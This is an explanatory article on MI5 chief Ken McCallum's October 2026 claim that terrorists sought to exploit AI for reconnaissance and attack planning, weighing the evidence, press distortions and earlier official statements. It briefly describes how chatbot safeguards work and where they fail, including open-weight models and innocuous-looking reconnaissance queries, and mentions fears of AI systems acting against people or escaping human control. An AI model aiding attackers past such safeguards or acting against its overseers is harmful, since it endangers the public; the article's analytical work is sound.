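# MI5's October 2026 statement that terrorists are using AI to plan attacks, and the evidence for it

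## MI5, its yearly threat speech and the terms of the question

MI5, officially the Security Service, is the United Kingdom's domestic intelligence agency. It investigates terrorism, spying and sabotage, and its Director General gives a public speech about those threats roughly once a year. In the speech of 13 October 2026, the Director General, Sir Ken McCallum, said that MI5 had caught terrorists "seeking to exploit AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methodologies", as quoted in LADbible's *MI5 Chief warns of growing terror AI threat* (2026). Reconnaissance means gathering information about a possible target before an attack, and attack methodology means how the attacker plans to carry it out, including the weapon, timing and preparation.

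Information on the subject also comes from prosecutors, who have put suspects' chatbot conversations before courts; AI companies, which have described users they banned; and researchers, who have posed as would-be attackers to see what chatbots would tell them. Not all of this information bears on the same question. A court record can show that a man consulted a chatbot, for example, without showing whether the chatbot was any use to him.

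### MI5 and the police

The *Security Service Act 1989* places MI5 under the authority of the Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary, and gives it the function of protecting national security, in particular against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, the agents of foreign powers and attempts to overthrow parliamentary democracy. Terrorism takes up a smaller share of MI5's work than it once did. McCallum said in October 2026 that the terrorism and state-threat missions were "pretty much of equal scale", according to CNN's *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026).

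Most of the terrorism that MI5 investigates is Islamist, with the extreme right wing second. MI5's *Countering terrorism* explains that much of the volume in both comes from people who radicalised themselves, decide on their own to attack and plan something simple, often with a blade or a vehicle. A chatbot might help a person acting alone, who has no experienced accomplice to ask, but a simple attack takes little expertise, which leaves less for a chatbot to add. In MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022), McCallum used the murder of the MP Sir David Amess to show that simple attacks can still do terrible harm.

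MI5 does not arrest or prosecute anyone. That falls to the police, mainly Counter Terrorism Policing, a network of specialist teams that works with MI5 throughout an investigation. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Our Network* lists eleven regional units and staff who specialise in forensics, financial inquiries and "digital exploitation", meaning the recovery of evidence from phones and computers. In London the two organisations share an operations centre. In Northern Ireland MI5's main partner is the Police Service of Northern Ireland.

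Few investigations end in an arrest from which the public could learn anything about AI. The Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025* (2026) counts 3,034 terrorism-related arrests in Great Britain in 2025, but 2,779 of them concerned support for Palestine Action, a group that the government banned that July, leaving 255 others. MI5 sees far more activity than these arrests reflect. In MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* (2021), McCallum described teams sorting through fragments of information, most of which are misleading or exaggerated, or reflect real terrorist discussions that never turn into a plot. The same could be true of a fragment that involves a chatbot.

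### The annual threat update

McCallum has led MI5 since 2020, and the setting of the speech has hardly changed. He delivers a prepared text at Thames House, MI5's London headquarters, to an invited audience (MI5, 2025), and then takes questions from journalists. MI5 publishes the prepared text. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) summarises the October speech and the answers together, so a line in the press coverage may come from either.

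The speech is not quite annual. The Week's *What are the main security threats facing the UK?* called the 2024 speech the first yearly update since 2022, and MI5 promises one only "from time to time" in its *Threats and Advice*.

The speech informs the public, but it also has other purposes, which McCallum has been fairly open about. In 2021 he gave recruitment as one reason for speaking publicly. He also argued for a new law on state threats and pressed technology companies to give investigators access to encrypted messages under warrant. The speaker therefore chooses which facts to present and often has a request to make, though this does not make his factual statements untrue.

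Secrecy limits the detail McCallum can offer. MI5's policy is to keep its methods confidential, and the Home Office warns that saying too much about sensitive techniques may encourage terrorists to change their behaviour. Outsiders can therefore check some statements much more easily than others. When McCallum talked in 2021 about right-wing extremists and weapons, he named Dean Morrice, who had received an eighteen-year prison sentence the month before, and anyone could look the case up. In 2022 he said that MI5 and the police had disrupted 37 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2017, but listeners have no list of plots to check that number against.

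### The threat level

MI5 gives the speech, but a different body, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), sets the national terrorism threat level. JTAC sits in MI5's headquarters, and its members come from 16 government departments and agencies, according to Heffer's *How the UK's terror threat levels work*. Ministers take no part in setting the level.

JTAC uses five levels to rate how likely an attack is. Low means an attack is highly unlikely, moderate means one is possible but not expected, substantial means one is likely, and severe means one is highly likely. Critical, the top level, means an attack is highly likely and expected soon.

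According to ProtectUK's *Current terrorism threat level*, a page on a counter-terrorism advice site for businesses and the public, JTAC weighs the available intelligence, terrorists' capabilities and intentions, and the timescale when it sets the threat level. A level stays in place until JTAC changes it.

The UK's national threat level was severe in October 2026. JTAC had raised it from substantial on 30 April, the day after an attacker stabbed two Jewish men in Golders Green, north London. In *UK National Threat Level*, the Security Minister, Dan Jarvis (2026), wrote to the chair of the Home Affairs Select Committee that JTAC had considered all relevant intelligence and information. Two weeks later, in *National security developments and the national threat level*, he told Parliament that severe means an attack is highly likely in the next six months, and that the level had last been severe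 from November 2021 to February 2022.

The government's announcement, *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026), attributed the rise to a growing threat from Islamist and extreme right-wing individuals and small groups in Britain, and said the Golders Green stabbing was only part of the reason. Neither the announcement nor Jarvis's statement to Parliament mentions AI, so the rise can't be taken as a judgement about it. JTAC may well have considered AI under "capabilities", but nothing in the published reasons shows this.

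### How a person reaches an AI model

Most of the evidence about terrorists and AI concerns chatbots, which are programs that write replies to what a user types. Each chatbot uses a model, which is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a developer has adjusted by training on huge amounts of text. How much an investigator can learn afterwards depends heavily on whose computer holds that file.

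The company behind a hosted chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, keeps the model's weights on its own machines. Every message passes through those machines, so the company can apply safeguards, which are measures that make an AI system refuse harmful requests or alert its operator to them. Developers train the model itself to decline certain requests, and many also run automatic filters over the questions and answers. Staff may then review an account and close it, or in serious cases tell the police. Companies also keep records for varying periods, which can include the account's contact details, the times of use and the conversations.

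Safeguards refuse some innocent questions and let some harmful ones through. Requests for help with reconnaissance are also harder for a company to recognise than requests for help with weapons, at least from a single message, and better engineering will not entirely remove this problem. A request for information on explosives looks suspicious, but a question about a public building usually does not, because tourists, delivery drivers and people planning a wedding ask the same thing.

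The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer or a rented one. Meta, Alibaba and Mistral have all released models this way. Developers train many of these models to refuse harmful requests, but they cannot enforce the refusals once the model is on someone else's machine. They cannot see the conversations, so they have no records of them. They also have no user account to close and cannot recall the copy.

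Outsiders are least likely to notice the use of an open-weight model when it is private, so a low count of known cases is weak evidence that few people do it. But the strongest open-weight models need expensive hardware, and the ones that fit on an ordinary laptop are weaker. Some businesses offer open-weight models as an online service, and the operator then has records of their use. A person who runs a model at home may also leave traces on the device, which police can search if they seize it.

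### Attempt, answer and uplift

When people say that terrorists "are using AI", they may mean any of three things:

- terrorists try to get help from AI (the attempt);
- AI gives them an answer they can use (the answer);
- the answer makes an attack likelier or more harmful than it would otherwise have been (uplift).

A harmless, invented example shows how much these can differ. A man wants to return a library book on Saturday and asks a chatbot when the town library closes. He could also have found the opening hours on the library's website.

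The man's chat history shows that he typed the question, so it is easy to establish that he tried. To establish whether he got a usable answer, somebody has to read the reply and check it. Perhaps the chatbot replied "four o'clock" and the library does close at four. But if it declined to answer or gave last winter's hours, he tried and got nothing usable.

Suppose the chatbot gave him the right closing time and he returned his book on time. Without the chatbot, he would have found the closing time on the website a minute later, so the uplift is close to nil, even though he used AI and got a correct answer.

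If the website had been in a language he could not read, the chatbot would have given him something he lacked. If he were someone who gives up after one failed search, it might have made the difference between going and staying at home. If he had needed to compare the hours of forty libraries, it might have saved him an afternoon, even though all the hours were public. So information being available elsewhere counts against uplift but does not rule it out. A chatbot can also leave someone worse off, as it would have if it had given him the wrong hours and sent him to a locked door.

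Uplift is the extra capability a person gains from AI over what they could do with a search engine, books or other people. It is the hardest of the three to demonstrate, because it requires knowing what the person could have done without AI. Researchers can get closer by giving similar tasks to two groups of people, one with AI and one without, and comparing the results, but they cannot do this with real terrorists planning attacks. McCallum used the term in October 2026, when he spoke of a concern that "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift", as CNN reported. He tied the concern to whether governments put effective guardrails around the technology.

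A suspect's attempt to use AI matters even if it provides no uplift. It can show what the suspect had in mind, and a saved conversation may give police evidence that a library visit would not. But the attempt alone is weak evidence of whether AI has made the attacker more dangerous.

### What each kind of evidence observes

- Official statements give the conclusions of people who have seen secret material. The fullest sort is an all-source assessment, which combines intelligence, police material, technical tests and public information. The public normally gets the conclusion without the material.
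- Criminal cases show what one suspect asked and, if the prosecution puts the replies before the court, what the chatbot answered.
- Extremists' own posts, guides and videos show what they make with AI and what they recommend to each other.
- AI companies' records show misuse that a company detected on its own service, which leaves out privately run open-weight models.
- Safeguard tests, in which researchers pose as malicious users, show whether a chatbot will answer a harmful request. Unless the researchers also measure what people can do without the chatbot, such a test cannot show uplift.

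## What McCallum said on 13 October 2026

McCallum's speech dealt mostly with Russia, Iran, China and terrorism, and only part of it was about AI. He addressed terrorists' use of AI in a single sentence: "We've caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methodologies". He ended it by saying that AI-enabled drones were "adding a new twist". LADbible and the Turkish state news agency Anadolu, in *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*, both print the sentence in those words, so there is little doubt about what he said, though it is less clear how much he meant by it.

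### The sentence, phrase by phrase

McCallum said that MI5 had already "caught" people, which went further than warnings from officials that terrorists might one day turn to AI. But "caught" need not mean arrested, since MI5 does not arrest anyone. An officer may have seen a suspect's messages during an investigation, or the police may have found a chat history on a seized phone. Some of these people may never have been charged.

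The word also limits the claim to people MI5 knows about, and it may have missed others. The people it knows about may be worse at hiding what they do, so their use of AI may not show how a more careful attacker would use it.

McCallum used the plural "terrorists", so he was talking about at least two people, but the word does not show how many. It is MI5's own label, and it does not show whether any of them were convicted of terrorism offences or what their ideology was. Elsewhere in the speech, Anadolu Agency reports, McCallum said that al-Qaeda and Islamic State still "direct and inspire attacks", and that the most marked trend of the past year was a rise in cases where extreme anti-immigration and anti-Muslim grievances turn into terrorist intent. The people MI5 caught using AI could have come from either background, or from both.

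The most important words are "seeking to exploit", which describe an attempt. They cover someone who asked a chatbot for help and was refused, someone who got a wrong answer, and someone who got a correct answer and used it. "To improve" likewise gives the purpose of the attempt, not its result. McCallum therefore claimed that terrorists have tried to get help from AI, but not that AI gave them usable answers or that any answer made them more dangerous. He did not deny it either, and MI5 may know of successful cases and have reasons for keeping quiet about them.

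McCallum did not say what kind of AI the suspects used, or whether a company was running it. Most people will think of a chatbot, but "AI" also covers image generators, translation tools and the software that steers a drone.

"Reconnaissance" is also a broad word. Questions about a target can look ordinary, so MI5 probably needed other information about a person before it could treat their questions as preparation for an attack. If so, its finding depends at least as much on what it knew about the suspect as on what he typed. "Attack methodologies" is just as broad. McCallum did not say that anyone asked for information on explosives, though someone may well have.

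McCallum's words about drones are the hardest to interpret. An AI-enabled drone uses software to do some of a pilot's work, such as steering or recognising objects. McCallum may have meant that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use such drones, or that the drones are a technical development that makes the general problem worse. Reuters interpreted him in the second way and reported the drones as a separate challenge.

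He gave no dates in the sentence. MI5 could have caught these people in the month before the speech or two years earlier, and chatbots improved a great deal in that time. Some of the cases may not have been new to his audience. Insurance Journal's *UK Spy Chief Warns of AI Danger, Though Not Disaster-Movie Doom* (2025) reports that he had already said in October 2025 that terrorists used AI for propaganda and target reconnaissance.

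CNN, LADbible and Anadolu Agency all quote the speech at some length, but none of them gives a number of cases, an ideology, a product, a date or an outcome for the claim about AI, so a journalist has nowhere to start in checking it. McCallum gave details that a journalist could follow up on other subjects. CNN reports that he put the number of arrests connected with Iran at more than 50 and mentioned a man whom prosecutors had charged the month before with preparing to sabotage a drone factory in Swindon.

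### His other remarks about AI

McCallum made several other claims about AI in October, and he was surer of some than others. A few describe what MI5 says it has observed, and others describe what he expects or fears.

McCallum was most definite about computer security. AFP's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Today AI is already supercharging the cybersecurity contest between attackers and defenders." This describes the present, but it covers criminals and hostile states as well as terrorists, and defenders as well as attackers.

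His remark about propaganda is less clear because the reports differ. According to LADbible, he said that AI can produce propaganda and radicalising material tailored to the individual, which describes a capability. Reuters has AI "producing" it, which sounds as if it is already happening. Either way, the remark is about how people come to hold extremist views, and a tailored video can radicalise somebody who never asks a chatbot for help with an attack.

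McCallum came closest to saying whether AI makes attackers more capable when he mentioned a possible "capability uplift" for unsophisticated actors. CNN does not say whether this was in the prepared text or in an answer to a journalist. If it was an answer, he may have chosen his words less carefully. Either way, he was making a forecast about what "may" happen, and he tied it to weak guardrails. He spoke only of attempts when he discussed terrorists MI5 had caught, and he did not say that MI5 has seen AI make unskilled attackers more capable.

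McCallum was most worried about biological weapons. He said AI's potential to "change the stakes" on them was "not yet realised", but that this was the misuse to which he would attach "the greatest weight". He ranked it above a danger that MI5 says it has already met, which is reasonable because a biological attack could kill far more people than a stabbing. His ranking is therefore little evidence of how common any kind of misuse is. He also left open who would be responsible. Anadolu Agency and Reuters both describe the fear as one about terrorists or extremist groups, but the sentence that LADbible quotes does not mention them. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian that well-resourced groups and states were the more immediate concern.

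McCallum also talked about AI as a danger in its own right. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*, an article by Constantin (2026) on the technology site The Next Web, quotes him as saying that people have no experience of "facing an actor which is smarter than we are". This fear is about AI systems acting against people on their own. It is unrelated to whether a terrorist got useful advice from a chatbot, although news reports often mention the two together.

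### How news reports changed the wording

Several outlets quoted the key sentence accurately but gave a stronger version of it elsewhere on the page. The clearest example is *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026), on the Indian news site Rediff. The article says that MI5 had caught terrorists "seeking to exploit" AI. The key points listed above it say that terrorists are "already attempting to exploit" AI, and the page's description, a summary that search engines can display under a link, says that they are "already exploiting" it.

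A report on the Russian site Life.ru, *От кибератак до биологического оружия* (2026), also begins by saying that terrorists already use AI to gather information and improve their methods of attack, then adds that MI5 has identified such cases.

| Where the wording appeared | Wording | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| LADbible, page description | terrorists "have been caught trying to exploit AI" | They tried |
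| Constantin, line under the headline | terrorists are "already trying to use AI" | They are still trying |
| Reuters | MI5 has caught potential attackers "using it to try to improve" | They used AI, perhaps without benefit |
| Khanna, page description | terrorists are "already exploiting AI for attack capabilities" | AI is helping them |
| Life.ru, opening line (translated) | terrorists "already use" AI to improve methods of attack | AI is helping them |

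McCallum's sentence and LADbible's version of it would correctly describe a man who asked a chatbot a dozen questions and was refused every time. Reuters' version arguably would too, since he used the chatbot and was trying to improve his plans. But it would be wrong to say that he was exploiting AI for attack capabilities, because he got nothing from it.

Reuters also changed "terrorists" to "potential attackers". The new wording is more cautious, since it does not treat the suspects as proven terrorists, but also more specific, because some terrorists raise money or spread propaganda rather than carry out attacks themselves.

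LADbible's headline can also mislead because it combines a "growing terror AI threat" with right-wing extremism among children as young as 13. McCallum described MI5's investigation of a radicalised 13-year-old, which he said had helped a foreign partner prevent a lethal attack, but neither LADbible nor Anadolu Agency reports any link between that child and AI. The word "growing" also seems to be LADbible's own. McCallum's sentence includes no earlier figure for comparison, so it cannot show growth.

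Most of this is probably just editors saving space by cutting "seeking to" from the official wording, "seeking to exploit". The cut still matters, because people who repeat the claim later are more likely to have seen the short version.

### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

In the same speech, McCallum announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC). According to Constantin, it sits inside MI5 and draws on experts from the AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests AI models; the National Crime Agency, which deals with serious and organised crime; and the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises on computer security. Khanna reports that AITAC will produce all-source assessments.

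AITAC is MI5's third centre of this kind. JTAC does similar work on terrorism, and another unit covers threats from states. All three bring together people from different organisations to reach one judgement. Constantin, citing Politico Europe, reports that when a journalist asked how AITAC would work, McCallum said it would give the government "a single version of the truth". Otherwise, departments might offer ministers competing views.

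AITAC could combine intelligence about suspects with technical testing of AI, which none of its members can easily do alone. If MI5 knew that a suspect had asked a chatbot for help with a certain type of weapon, the AI Security Institute could examine whether the reply was accurate and whether someone with the suspect's skills could have found the same information elsewhere. Together, the chat history and the test results would be much better evidence about uplift than either is separately. This is a guess about how AITAC will work, but its membership would allow it.

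McCallum said AITAC's task was to "separate the bluster from the realities", which implies that he thinks some claims about AI and national security are unsound. He made his own statement about terrorists in the speech in which he announced AITAC, so unless the centre was already working by then, the statement rests on the judgement of MI5's existing teams.

A single version of the truth can also hide disagreement. If an analyst at the AI Security Institute thinks MI5 is overestimating a danger, ministers may never hear about it once AITAC has settled on one view. Specialists in different fields can also make the same mistake when they all work from the same reports. JTAC faces this problem too, but outsiders have had years to get used to its five levels and can see when one changes. LADbible describes AITAC as a body that will inform the government, and mentions no public equivalent of those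 levels. If AITAC publishes nothing, people outside government will still depend on what the Director General chooses to say.

### How much weight the statement can bear

The main reason to believe McCallum is that he sees intelligence the public can't. Some of it concerns people who have not committed a crime, or whom prosecutors decide not to charge, so their use of AI would never come out in court. MI5 would be among the first to know if terrorists had begun asking chatbots for help.

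After 30 years in MI5 and "untold thousands" of reported threats, McCallum told his audience, "I'm not easy to alarm, and neither is my organisation", as Khanna quotes him. He was vouching for his own judgement, and people say such things when they want a warning to carry more weight. His remarks on Russia are slightly better evidence of his caution, because someone who wanted every threat to sound as bad as possible would have left them out. He said that Russia's conduct was not that of "a great power with the strategic upper hand", and he spoke of Russian internet trolls "who didn't appear to do all that much" over the years.

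The wording of the AI sentence also helps. McCallum made a weaker claim than that terrorists were using AI to plan attacks, though nobody outside government could have contradicted him if he had said that.

The claim is also likely to be true because chatbots are now an ordinary way to look things up. It would be surprising if none of the people MI5 investigates had ever asked one about an attack. But that also makes the statement less informative. A similar statement about search engines would have been true twenty years ago, and we would have learned little from it about how dangerous search engines were.

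McCallum published no cases, so nobody outside MI5 can check the claim. He had named Dean Morrice in 2021, and there may be good reasons why he did not name anyone in 2026. Details could prejudice a trial or show other people which products are worth trying. He declined to say more about a suspected Iranian-linked plot against RAF Fairford, an airbase in Gloucestershire, because investigations were continuing.

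MI5 also has an interest in how people receive the statement. In *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, a comment piece on the website UnHerd, Adler (2026) argues that MI5 is not apolitical. Adler, who worked alongside the service on and off for 20 years, describes its officers as a type of civil servant and says that the service has to ensure its own survival in a "cutthroat public spending environment". McCallum had just announced a new centre, which a new threat helps to justify.

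MI5's interest in funding is a fair reason for caution, since it might lead MI5 to talk about AI more than it otherwise would and to pick its most striking examples. That interest is much weaker evidence that MI5 invented the examples. MI5 also has a reason to say too little, because a public statement that AI gives terrorists good advice would encourage more of them to try it.

MI5's own recent record raises a more serious objection. In 2022 the government went to the High Court to stop the BBC from identifying an MI5 informant who had attacked his partner, known publicly as Beth, with a machete. An MI5 officer told the court in a witness statement that the service had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informants are. This was false, because MI5 had told a BBC reporter that the man was an informant while trying to persuade the reporter not to run a story about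 him. MI5 relied on the same false account when Beth brought her own claim to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies. In July 2025 the High Court found serious flaws in the inquiries MI5 had put forward to explain what went wrong, and said it could not rely on their conclusions.

McCallum apologised in full and said that MI5 took its duty to give courts accurate information very seriously. On accountability more generally, MI5 says that people outside the service check its work. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers, can examine secret material, a senior judge oversees MI5's use of surveillance, and the tribunal can rule against it. Any of them could in principle ask to see the cases behind the statement on AI. But this oversight did not stop false evidence from reaching the courts. The truth came out because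 the BBC had its own record of what MI5 had told its reporter.

The false evidence was about MI5's own conduct, and in court MI5 was defending a policy it cared about a great deal. McCallum's sentence about AI describes what other people did, and he had less to lose by being accurate. Even so, the Beth case shows that a senior MI5 officer's position doesn't guarantee that a formal statement is accurate, including in court, where lying is a crime. A line in a speech deserves at least as much caution. Nobody outside government has a record of these AI cases to check it against, as the BBC had in the Beth case.

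On balance, it is reasonable to accept the statement as McCallum worded it. MI5 was in a position to know, and the claim is modest and would be odd if false. But his authority does not support the stronger versions in the press, which he never endorsed.

### Responses to the speech

Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, welcomed the attention to AI in *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (2026). She said that any militant group with internet access can now produce highly personalised content, and that initiatives such as AITAC make sense. Her example was a news programme with an AI-generated presenter, which Islamic State supporters made after the 2024 attack on a Russian concert venue. The programme is good evidence that extremists use AI for propaganda, but not that they use it to improve reconnaissance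 or attack methods, which McCallum said he had caught terrorists trying to do.

Pandith criticised the speech for what it left out. McCallum mentioned "polarizing algorithms", the systems social media companies use to decide what to show each user, only in passing, and she thought he underplayed how much they help to radicalise people. She also argued that governments still understand too little about why children and adolescents are drawn to extremism, and that they need different ways of helping different age groups. She noted that he never used the word "hate", although hate crimes in England and Wales rose by 7 percent in the year to March 2026.

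If she is right about algorithms, the AI that matters most to terrorism may be software that a future attacker never deliberately uses. A recommendation system selects videos for a teenager without being asked, and if those videos drew him towards violence, MI5 would not count him as "seeking to exploit AI". On this view, even a complete count of terrorists who had consulted chatbots would miss a large part of AI's effect.

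Adler wrote that the speech "read like the script of a spy movie", citing its lines about AI, drones and bioweapons. He described these as things McCallum had "warned of" and omitted the words "we've caught". This turned a report of something MI5 had found into a warning and made it sound more speculative than it was, the opposite of what happened on Rediff.

McCallum had highlighted MI5's success in stopping a growing number of far-right plots. Adler replied that most of these plots fail because they take place online, where the authorities can stop them early. The same point applies to AI, though Adler did not make that connection. Someone who plans an attack with the help of a company's chatbot is also doing part of the planning online, and may leave a written record of his intentions with a business that can pass it to the police. Using AI may therefore make MI5 more likely to catch some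 plotters. That would also fit what McCallum said, since he could describe only the terrorists who had been found out.

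## Earlier official statements on terrorists and AI

McCallum had made much the same claim a year earlier, in his annual threat update of 16 October 2025. Near the end he said that "would-be terrorists already try to harness AI" for propaganda, weapons research and target reconnaissance, according to the full text that MI5 released. *'A new era'* (Paton Walsh, 2025), CNN's report on the update, opened instead with a 35 percent rise in the number of people MI5 was investigating for possible work for hostile governments.

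In his next sentence in 2025, McCallum used a stronger verb for those governments. He said that "state actors exploit AI" to manipulate elections and improve their cyber attacks, whereas terrorists "try to harness" it. A little later, when introducing the separate subject of AI systems that might escape human control, he promised to choose his words carefully because of "the risk of hype and scare-mongering". The earlier contrast in verbs looks deliberate too. In 2026 he also used "exploit" for terrorists, but qualified it as "seeking to exploit".

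### What changed between 2025 and 2026

| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "already try to harness" | "caught" them "seeking to exploit" |
| Actor | "Would-be terrorists" | "Terrorists" |
| Uses named | Propaganda, weapons research, target reconnaissance | Reconnaissance and attack methodologies, with AI-enabled drones as a "new twist" |
| Evidence offered | None | MI5's word that it had caught people, without cases or figures |

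The claim that terrorists try AI was therefore a year old when McCallum repeated it. The word "caught" and the drones were new.

In 2025 McCallum did not say how he knew what would-be terrorists were doing. He may have been drawing on MI5's own investigations, information from a foreign agency, or cases already reported in the press. In 2026 he said that "we" had caught people doing this, so at least some of his knowledge came from MI5's own work or work it shared with the police. But he gave no dates, so he may already have had the same people in mind in the 2025 speech.

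McCallum had not mentioned drones in his earlier remarks about terrorists and AI, but he had mentioned them in other speeches. In MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives latest threat update* (2024), he described a man from Coventry who had received a life sentence for designing a 3D-printed armed drone for Islamic State in west Africa. He did not suggest that the man had used AI.

The other differences in the table are smaller than they look. The 2026 list omits "weapons research", but "attack methodologies" can include the choice of a weapon. It also omits propaganda, but only because McCallum dealt with that in a separate remark. The two lists are therefore not evidence that terrorists had given up one use of AI and taken up another. The change from "would-be terrorists" to "terrorists" probably means little, since McCallum used "terrorists" and "would-be attackers" fairly loosely throughout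 the 2025 speech.

### McCallum's speeches from 2020 to 2024

AI first came up in McCallum's time as Director General as something MI5 itself might use. Police Professional's *Terrorists look for different targets as coronavirus cuts crowds*, which covers his first public address in October 2020, reports that MI5 was considering using AI to sift digital evidence, translate conversations and review hours of camera footage. In a lengthy summary of the same address by HSToday, an American security news site, McCallum describes technology in general as "often a tool for terrorism", but the summary does not mention terrorists using AI.

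In July 2021, his main technological worry was encrypted messaging. He also described extremists encouraging each other online and Dean Morrice's attempt to make a gun with a 3D printer, but the text from MI5 shows that he did not mention AI when he discussed terrorism. In November 2022 he returned to homemade guns and added a warning about right-wing influencers, but did not mention AI anywhere in the speech that MI5 published. The date explains much of this, because OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, and before then most people had no useful chatbot.

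McCallum gave no annual update in 2023. That October he appeared in the United States with the other security chiefs of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership between the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Counter Terror Business, a trade magazine, quotes him as saying that the risks of AI included "enabling terrorism and the spread of dangerous knowledge". In the quotation he describes what AI might do and does not claim that MI5 had seen it happen.

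McCallum's October 2024 speech mentioned AI only as a tool MI5 uses to find threats in large amounts of information, although hundreds of millions of people had used a chatbot by then. techUK's *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update* (2024), a technology trade association's summary of the speech, also mentions AI only in that role. McCallum did not mention terrorists using AI even when he said it was "hard to overstate the centrality of the online world" in enabling current threats, or when he then discussed teenagers who had planned attacks or posted material that inspired attacks.

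That omission is weak evidence about what terrorists were doing. MI5 may already have had undisclosed cases, and the head of the FBI had spoken about people misusing AI in this way a year earlier. But the omission suggests that McCallum did not yet think AI was one of the terrorism problems the public most needed to hear about. In 2025 he gave it one sentence, outside the terrorism section of his speech, and in 2026 he announced a new centre to assess AI threats.

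McCallum's interest in AI clearly grew. Terrorists' use of it may have grown too, but the speeches are a poor measure of that, because AI was widely discussed by 2025 and a speaker who wants the public to listen will talk about it.

McCallum has given a running total of the late-stage attack plots that MI5 and the police have disrupted since 2017: 27 in the 2020 speech, 29 in 2021, 37 in 2022 and 43 in 2024. These totals let anyone see how fast the number is rising. If he also gave a yearly number of terrorism investigations in which a suspect had asked AI for help, listeners could at least see whether the practice was spreading, and the number alone would probably not help a terrorist.

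### Jonathan Hall's warnings

Jonathan Hall, a barrister and the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, has written more about terrorism and AI than any other British official. He does not work for MI5, and his main task is to report to Parliament each year on how the terrorism laws are working. He can see secret material, but the examples he has used in his speeches on AI are public. His job also gives him a reason to think about things that have not happened yet, because Parliament may need years to fix a gap in the law.

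In the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Generative AI, Drones, and Terrorism* (2024), a speech he gave that October, Hall listed seven ways in which generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, sound or images, might contribute to terrorism:

- propaganda productivity, such as quick translation into many languages;
- propaganda innovation, such as convincing fake videos;
- chatbot radicalisation, in which a chatbot draws its user towards terrorism;
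- attack facilitation, meaning practical help with reconnaissance or weapons;
- attack innovation, meaning new kinds of attack, including cyber attacks and the use of AI in drones;
- moderation evasion, in which terrorists produce more material than technology companies can remove;
- social degradation, in which disinformation leaves a society angrier and more divided.

The people McCallum said MI5 had caught would come under attack facilitation, and the drones he mentioned would come under attack innovation. Hall had named both two years earlier, but only as possibilities. He was most concerned about chatbot radicalisation, because laws against terrorist speech assume that the speaker is human.

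Hall gave no example in the speech of a terrorist who had asked AI for help with an attack. The actual misuse he cited was by states. In February 2024 OpenAI had warned that five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used AI to research satellites and intelligence agencies and to improve their cyber attacks. Hall said that "we don't know precisely how GenAI is going to be exploited by terrorists". He admitted that he was assuming, without proof, that terrorist words and images cause violence in the real world.

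In January 2024 Hall used a popular platform to make a chatbot that imitated Osama bin Laden, and found it very easy. This is decent evidence that the platform's rules were weak at the time. It doesn't show that any terrorist had made such a chatbot, or that one would have persuaded anybody.

Hall was also worried about overreaction and compared AI with cars. A terrorist used a car to kill people on Westminster Bridge in 2017, and terrorists can also use cars for reconnaissance, but nobody proposes to ban cars. He thought people accept this risk because regulation covers both manufacturers and drivers.

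In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, his annual report on that year, published in July 2025, Hall (2025) wrote that generative AI "will be exploited by terrorists" and assessed whether existing law was adequate for each of the same seven categories. "Will be" is firmer than the "potential" harms of the year before, but it is still a forecast. According to the John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI*, he said that AI "could" be used for attack planning, and suggested a ban on creating or possessing computer programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred.

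In the part of his July 2025 report about the present, Hall wrote that terrorist chatbots already existed, and that people offered them as fun or satire, but that they would promote terrorism if prompted in the right way. Three months later, McCallum said that would-be terrorists were already trying AI for weapons research and reconnaissance. The two statements are compatible. MI5 may have known about cases that Hall could not publish, or Hall may have finished writing before they happened.

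Hall returned to the subject in December 2025, in the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *National security* (2025). He criticised the government's National Security Strategy for not making the online world a major theme, and said that the online world gives adversaries opportunities for surveillance, cyber attacks and new forms of attack. His only example of a chatbot influencing an attacker was a man who took a crossbow to Windsor in 2021 to try to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had encouraged him. That case predated ChatGPT, and Hall did not mention any help with reconnaissance or weapons.

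Researchers have since tried to find real examples for Hall's categories. In *Technology evolves the tactics*, an article for the research centre CREST, Stevenson (2025) cites a video that a pro-Islamic State account released in March 2025, in which an AI-generated figure gave information on explosives. Stevenson classes the video as attack facilitation, and it may well have been dangerous. But it shows only that somebody used AI to present the information, which a person could have done instead, and doesn't show where the information came from.

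In December 2025, an article about Hall's report from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, went further than Hall had. It described attack planning and propaganda as uses of AI that "already exist on an ever-growing scale", and focused instead on chatbots that radicalise people. Hall had said in July only that AI could be used for attack planning. McCallum's speech in October gave some grounds for "already exist", since he had said that would-be terrorists were trying it, but he gave no figures to support "ever-growing".

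### American and UN-backed assessments

In October 2023, Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, hosted a meeting of the Five Eyes security chiefs. According to Counter Terror Business, he said there that "we've seen people" use AI to look for information on explosives, or to hide that they were looking for it. Wray was describing something the FBI had observed, three years before McCallum used the word "caught". At the same event, McCallum spoke only of a risk.

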